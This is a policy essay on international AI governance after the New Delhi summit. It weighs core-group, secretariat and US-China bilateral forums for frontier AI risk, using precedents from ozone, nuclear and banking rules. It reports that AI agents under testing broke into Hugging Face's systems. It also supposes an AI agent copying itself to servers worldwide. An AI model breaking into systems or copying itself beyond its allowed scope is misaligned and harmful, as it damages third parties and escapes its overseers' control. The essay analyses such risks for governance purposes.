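The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) limits the ministers' role in promoting outside evaluations to frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". Rwanda and Chile could easily endorse this because they had no such models, while the United States had several. This limit may be why 27 states could agree on the most detailed passage about severe risk in any summit text.

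Gilligan's solution works less well between direct rivals. The state that would accept 30 days of testing might do so only if its main competitor accepted at least 20. If the competitor offers only 2, the first state may cut its testing for fear of falling behind, much as Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because of other developers. An agreement could therefore set very different requirements for Kenya and the United States, but would probably have to set similar ones for the United States and China.

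The trade-off appears to be real in China's case. China stayed out of the Seoul ministers' statement but endorsed the more general declarations from the other three summits. Talks on military AI followed the same pattern. In 2023, China was among about 60 countries that endorsed a modest call to action in The Hague. A year later, it declined to support a more concrete blueprint at a follow-up meeting in Seoul, as DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reported. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that "we will never have the whole world on board".

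### Do signatures count as engagement?

The New Delhi Declaration has almost no depth by the measure that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used, because a government could endorse it and carry on as before. Compliance will therefore be no evidence of whether its signatories are willing to cooperate on frontier security.

The Indian government clearly valued the number of signatures. Nolan reported that the declaration was expected on Friday but came out late on Saturday. Its wording had hardly changed in eleven days, so the hosts may have used the extra time to collect endorsements.

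Agreements without hard commitments sometimes lead to stronger ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did not require any country to cut production of any chemical, yet it prepared the way for the Montreal Protocol two years later. But in Vienna, governments had named the danger, arranged for research and regular meetings, and agreed on a procedure for adding binding protocols. The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm and included plans for research and another summit, so it is closer to this model than the New Delhi Declaration is.

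Signatures can also mislead about who is involved. Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris but stayed in the network of government safety institutes, while many states that did sign have no such institute. A government's engagement is easier to judge from what it does between summits, such as appointing someone to handle AI incidents, paying for tests or sending the same specialists to successive meetings. By the Geneva summit, researchers could check how many of the 89 states that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration had done any of these things.

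## Should catastrophic risk be negotiated in a smaller forum?

Critics of the broad summits often propose a smaller forum to restore attention to catastrophic AI risk. Whether they are right depends partly on whether governments stopped discussing that risk altogether or only at the summits. Through 2025 and early 2026, most of the remaining work was technical, at the safety institutes and in the scientific report. In September 2026, presidents and foreign ministers took up the subject again outside the summit series.

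### The Security Council takes up loss of control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. On 23 September, Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue told the UN Security Council about the attack, as Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio also briefed the Council.

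A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* said the main aim was to draw attention to the practical risk of losing control of AI in ways that threaten states. The diplomat gave the example of algorithms starting a war by reacting to one another, and thought such dangers were clearly within the Council's mandate.

Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification methods, and international reporting of serious incidents. Apart from the weapons agreements, these proposals were close to the work that ministers and leaders had begun in Seoul and that the New Delhi Declaration left out.

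Governments disagreed about the remedy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, wanted an international framework to regulate AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, opposed a global regulator and wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. Members can state such positions at a briefing without having to reconcile them.

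The Security Council's interest in AI predates the attack on Hugging Face. It discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

The G7 and G20 did less. G7 leaders discussed incident sharing at Évian in June, a month before the attack. G20 leaders were not due to meet until December, in Miami. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, so a summit he hosts is unlikely to produce a strong text on frontier risk. Britain may be more willing to seek one. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that AI would be at the centre of the British G20 presidency in 2027.

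### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Two days after Kratsios spoke against a global regulator, his government announced an agreement with China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said that Xi Jinping had agreed to use the term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but a few days later a Chinese spokesperson was still referring to a dialogue on AI (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

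China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that Chinese and US officials had already held their first AI dialogue, during a round of trade talks in the United States (reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Officials from the two governments had discussed AI risk earlier, in Geneva in May 2024 under the Biden administration, but those talks did not become a regular series.

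In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the new dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported his account of the alert channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

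It is not yet confirmed that the exchange due by November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date as the 27th and described several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still treated the exchange as forthcoming. Abiri thought the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would take them beyond warning each other about accidents and towards preventing them.

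Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. But they did not put this in a written statement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that the governments had not explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They would also have to decide how much a human must do, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds has taken part in the decision but may not have controlled it.

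### A small forum with a crowded agenda

Only two governments take part in these talks, but their agenda is long. At the round that included the first AI dialogue, officials also discussed tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of their trade truce. In Shenzhen, the presidents met for about an hour. According to the two governments' accounts, they discussed AI as well as trade, Taiwan, drugs, migration, online fraud, Iran, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and Chinese purchases from American farmers.

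George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group who was in Shenzhen, told The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade was relatively straightforward compared with AI and chip exports, and that both sides might want to start there to show results. Critics blame the same tendency to favor easier subjects for the decline of safety at the summits. Cutting the number of governments from a hundred to two does not remove that tendency if the two have a dozen other issues to settle and send the same officials to handle them all.

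A forum can therefore have few members, a narrow agenda or both. Proposals for a core group usually assume both, but governments would have to arrange each separately. A group of ten that discussed only frontier security might spend more time on the subject than two presidents can.

### Did shocks do what the summits could not?

The events of 2026 suggest that the summit agenda does not determine whether leaders pay attention to catastrophic risk. In February, governments meeting in New Delhi issued a declaration that did not mention it. Seven months later, the Security Council was discussing loss of control and the two leading AI powers had agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, though the summit series' agenda was no narrower.

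The theory of punctuated equilibrium would predict that a sudden shock is followed by attention from top leaders. The attack is fairly clearly connected to the Council meeting, because the head of the attacked company spoke there. The only evidence connecting it to the alert channel is that the timing and subject fit. Washington and Beijing had other reasons to want an agreement in September, including a wish to show that their relations were improving.

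Great-power interest probably mattered at least as much as the shock. The United States rejected a global regulator and accepted a bilateral channel in the same week. The two proposals differ in more than the number of members, since only the regulator would have authority over American companies. Still, the administration was willing to discuss tests and incidents with its main rival while resisting international control of the technology.

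Earlier forums contributed to the response too. Bengio, who addressed the Council as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, also leads the report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Companies and governments could draw on ideas about testing and incident reporting that officials had been developing since Seoul.

Preparation of this kind affects how much governments can agree on after a shock. The Chernobyl nuclear accident happened in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that requires countries to notify one another of the time, place and nature of any accident whose radiation could cross a border. Negotiators could build on guidelines for such reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. If governments had agreed in New Delhi on what counts as a serious AI incident, Washington and Beijing could have adopted or adapted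 the definition in September. Attention returned to catastrophic risk despite the broad agenda, but the lack of preparatory work may have left leaders with less to agree on.

### The two-track proposal

Lucia Velasco, Robert Trager and their co-authors at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made the best-known proposal for protecting this preparatory work. In 2025 they suggested dividing the summit series into two linked tracks: a smaller one on advanced AI, and one on the wider effects of AI that would stay open to many more countries. Supporters of a core group and of broad participation would each get a forum designed for their purpose, and the link would keep either track from operating separately.

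Much depends on who belongs to the core group. The simplest rule would admit countries with frontier developers, but the United States and China would dominate the group. A rule based on influence over chip supply would add others, such as the Netherlands, which has no leading frontier developer but whose company ASML makes advanced equipment that chip factories need. A rule based on the ability to test models would admit the countries with safety institutes. The institutes' network already has ten members, but China is not one of them.

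A group built on all three rules might have ten to fifteen members. Companies could attend when the group discussed their models and leave when governments negotiated. Some membership choices would be difficult under any of the rules. India has a large AI industry and hosted a summit, but it has had less influence over the most capable models. Excluding it would offend a government whose help the summit series needs. The European Union might take one seat or several.

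The core group should take on tasks that large meetings do badly. It could work on the thresholds for severe risks that ministers promised in Seoul and decide under what test conditions a model counts as reaching them. It could also agree on how to exchange sensitive test results and what each government would do if a developer ignored a threshold. It would have no reason to discuss skills, public services or access to computing power, and a rule against adding such topics would protect its time as much as its small membership would.

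The core group would have to report to the wider track for the two to remain connected. Before each summit, for example, it could publish its definitions, its agreed thresholds and a list of its members' unkept promises, leaving out any test details that could help someone build a weapon. Governments in the wider track could question the core group's chair, send it problems to consider and decide whether to adopt its definitions at home. The core group might have to reply in writing within a fixed time, because otherwise the report could become a formality.

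The wider group should not have a veto over everything the core group does. If a hundred governments had to approve each threshold, negotiators would lose the advantage of a smaller forum. But the core group would have little claim to set standards for other governments if it could ignore their objections. Requiring it to publish its work and respond to them would be a middle course.

### Three alternatives

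Governments could protect frontier security without a core group, or combine one with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tracks | A core group on frontier security, many states on other subjects | Time and a group small enough to bargain | Members are hard to choose |
| Reserved sessions at a broad summit | All the summit's guests | Ministers' time | The next host can drop them |
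| Standing secretariat | Any state that joins | Continuity between hosts | Staff cannot supply political will |
| Bilateral talks alone | The United States and China | Privacy and speed | An unrelated quarrel can stop them |

Reserving a session is the easiest option to arrange, because a host can do it without anyone's permission. Seoul set aside part of its second day for this. The difficulty is the number of speakers. In a three-hour session, 12 delegations would have 15 minutes each, and 100 would have less than two. Two minutes is enough to read out a position, but ministers bargaining over a test threshold need time to hear objections, consult advisers and suggest different wording. A reserved session in an open summit therefore works best when a smaller group has already prepared the text, which brings it closer to the two-track design.

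A secretariat would address a different problem, the lack of follow-up between summits. When the series moved from Seoul to Paris, no official was responsible for checking what had happened to the thresholds. A staff of even ten people could keep a public list of promises, write to governments and companies before each summit, and put overdue items on the provisional agenda. A multi-year work plan would make it harder for a new host to drop its predecessor's work without explanation. The American objection to a global regulator need not apply, since the secretariat would keep records rather than regulate, though an administration suspicious of international institutions might oppose it anyway. Governments would also have to agree on who would fund it and where to base it. If they lost interest in a commitment, the secretariat could record that but could not make them act.

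Bilateral talks allow the United States and China, the two governments with the most influence over frontier AI, to negotiate without an audience. Any agreement to restrain both sides' most capable models will require such talks, but relying on them alone has drawbacks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) called the improvement in relations fragile. If officials handle AI risk within trade negotiations, a tariff dispute may postpone their meeting.

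Two governments also cannot make commitments for developers in other countries. France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have companies working on advanced models, and once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, people can run it in countries that took no part in the talks. Other governments could not rely on an unwritten understanding between two presidents, and might not know its terms.

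These arrangements have different weaknesses, so they work better together than as alternatives. A core group could let specialists keep meeting when relations between Washington and Beijing worsen, and a secretariat could carry the group's work from one host to the next. The bilateral channel could remain the quickest way to pass on an urgent warning.

### States outside the group would still bear the risks

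An engineered virus or an AI agent that had copied itself to servers around the world would spread beyond the core group's member countries. People in excluded countries could suffer from decisions they had no part in, perhaps more than people in member countries, since many poorer states have weaker hospitals and fewer cybersecurity specialists. As Delangue's testimony illustrates, those who suffer an incident may not be those who caused it. A core group limited to frontier developers and their governments would have included OpenAI but not necessarily Hugging Face.

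Supporters of a core group can reply that excluded states already bear these risks, and that a broad forum protects nobody if it fails to agree on any thresholds. This is a good answer when the choice is between a narrow agreement and none. It is less convincing if the members agree on something that benefits them and harms others, such as not disclosing incidents that might alarm their customers.

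Several measures would reduce that danger. A few seats could rotate among regions, as they do on the Security Council. Members could promise to warn any country likely to be affected by an incident, even if it is outside the group. The group could also hear from organisations that have suffered attacks. None of this would make outsiders equal to members, and governments that care most about equal standing would still prefer the UN.

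The case for exclusion also depends on the task. It is strong for sensitive weapons tests, which few governments need to see, but officials could negotiate the definition of a serious incident in public with little downside.

### Would rivals share what they know?

A government that reports a dangerous failure in one of its models gives its rival information about the model and possibly about how to attack it. The report may also embarrass a company the government wants to protect. So each side may prefer to receive warnings without sending any.

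An example with invented numbers shows when sharing can still make sense. Suppose two countries each have one serious incident a year. A country loses 2 points in secrecy and embarrassment by sending a warning, and gains 5 by receiving one. If both always send warnings, each has a net gain of 3 points a year. A country that stays silent for a year gains the full 5, but suppose the other side notices and never sends a warning again.

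Let p be the chance that the channel survives from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. Honest sharing is then worth 3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p), while silence is worth 5 once. Sharing is at least as good when 3/(1 − p) ≥ 5, which means p ≥ 0.4. If the channel has less than a 40% chance of surviving each year, neither side has enough reason to be honest.

The chance of detection also matters. If the other side notices a concealed incident only half the time, the channel must have at least a 57% chance of surviving each year. These figures apply only to this example, but they suggest two ways to make sharing more likely. Governments can protect the channel from trade disputes, and they can get better at discovering incidents independently. A standing forum could help with both. Governments are also more likely to share when doing so harms them less, which is a reason to begin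 with warnings that describe what a system did but not how it works.

Rivals have shared sensitive information and restrained themselves in small groups before. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting privately to agree on limits to nuclear exports. The larger group that grew out of those meetings published its guidelines in 1978. Neither superpower had to reveal its own weapon designs, and both wanted to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing may find it easier to cooperate against terrorists who want to use AI than to limit each other's most capable systems. But compliance would be harder to verify for AI models than for reactors, because a model is a file that someone can copy.

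Bessent described the AI dialogue as part of a relationship in which both countries keep competing. An exchange of test methods could fit within that relationship. An agreement to stop training a promising model would strain it far more, and no small forum has yet attempted one.

### Would other countries accept the rules?

Countries outside a core group might ignore its rules, especially if they suspected that the members had written them to protect their own companies. The nuclear suppliers faced this resentment when many developing countries complained that a self-selected cartel was restricting peaceful technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised to share. China has its own reasons for caution about small groups. In a joint statement with the Netherlands, reported by Elbalad News' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*,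 it supported multilateral rules for military AI and a role for the UN. Even fairly powerful states worry about being excluded. John Gong, a Beijing economist quoted in the same report, thought European countries did not want to be left out of talks on governing AI.

Banking offers a more hopeful precedent. In 1974, central bankers from a small group of mostly rich countries formed the Basel Committee, which had no power to make law. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted its 1988 standard on how much capital banks should hold. Some wanted their banks to do business in the members' markets, and others found it easier to copy a standard than to write one. The committee admitted China, India and Brazil in 2009, after the financial crisis had made the old membership look out of date.

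The same could happen with AI if the core group's members control the markets that developers want to enter. A company in a non-member state might test its models to the group's standard so it could sell them in the United States, China and Europe. This incentive would not affect a developer that wanted no foreign customers or released its model for free. The banking rules also took more than a decade and many revisions to be adopted, and frontier AI is changing faster than bank capital did.

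Other countries' willingness to accept a core group's rules would depend largely on the kind of rule. A common incident form would be easy to accept and would help their regulators. A limit on who may train the most capable models would preserve the current leaders' advantage, so governments that hope to catch up would have good reason to resist it. Core-group members could make such a limit easier to accept by offering access to safe models or computing power in return, but this would bring the wider agenda back into the negotiation.

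### A protected place in Geneva

Switzerland could try parts of this at the summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 without changing the whole summit series. The theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", doesn't settle whether the summit will address catastrophic risk, because "trust" could mean that governments have checked whether a model can help make a pathogen, or only that customers are comfortable using a chatbot. The summit also comes seven weeks after the UN Dialogue in New York, so Swiss officials can leave discussion among all countries to the UN and use some of their two days for work that a smaller group can finish.

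The agenda and the documents behind it would give a better indication than the theme.

| Agenda item | Evidence of a protected place | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for severe risks | Ministers negotiate a draft that includes test conditions | A sentence welcoming earlier work |
| Company promises from Seoul | Each company reports, including those without a framework | Companies use the session to present products |
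| Serious incidents | An agreed definition and a named contact in each government | A general promise to share information |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Ministers discuss its findings and respond to them | A side event |
| Work after the summit | The Emirates agree to continue the same items in 2028 | A new list of priorities |

A closed meeting of a core group would be a further sign, provided that its chair had to report to the other delegations before they left. The Swiss could invite ministers from the states with the most influence over frontier AI, along with a few rotating members, to meet for half a day. That time would not really be protected if the Swiss also invited the same ministers to discuss investment during it.

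The company reports might be uncomfortable for the co-chair because, by METR's count, G42 had published a safety framework but the other Emirati signatory, the Technology Innovation Institute, had not. Whether the hosts are willing to put both on the programme would be a small but fairly reliable test of how serious they are.

Much of this will be clear before June. Governments settled the New Delhi text before that summit opened, and work on thresholds takes months. To agree on thresholds in Geneva, officials would have to start exchanging drafts by early spring, with specialists from the testing institutes taking part. If the preparatory meetings have no such drafts to discuss, ministers will probably be unable to agree on more than a general statement in their half day in June.
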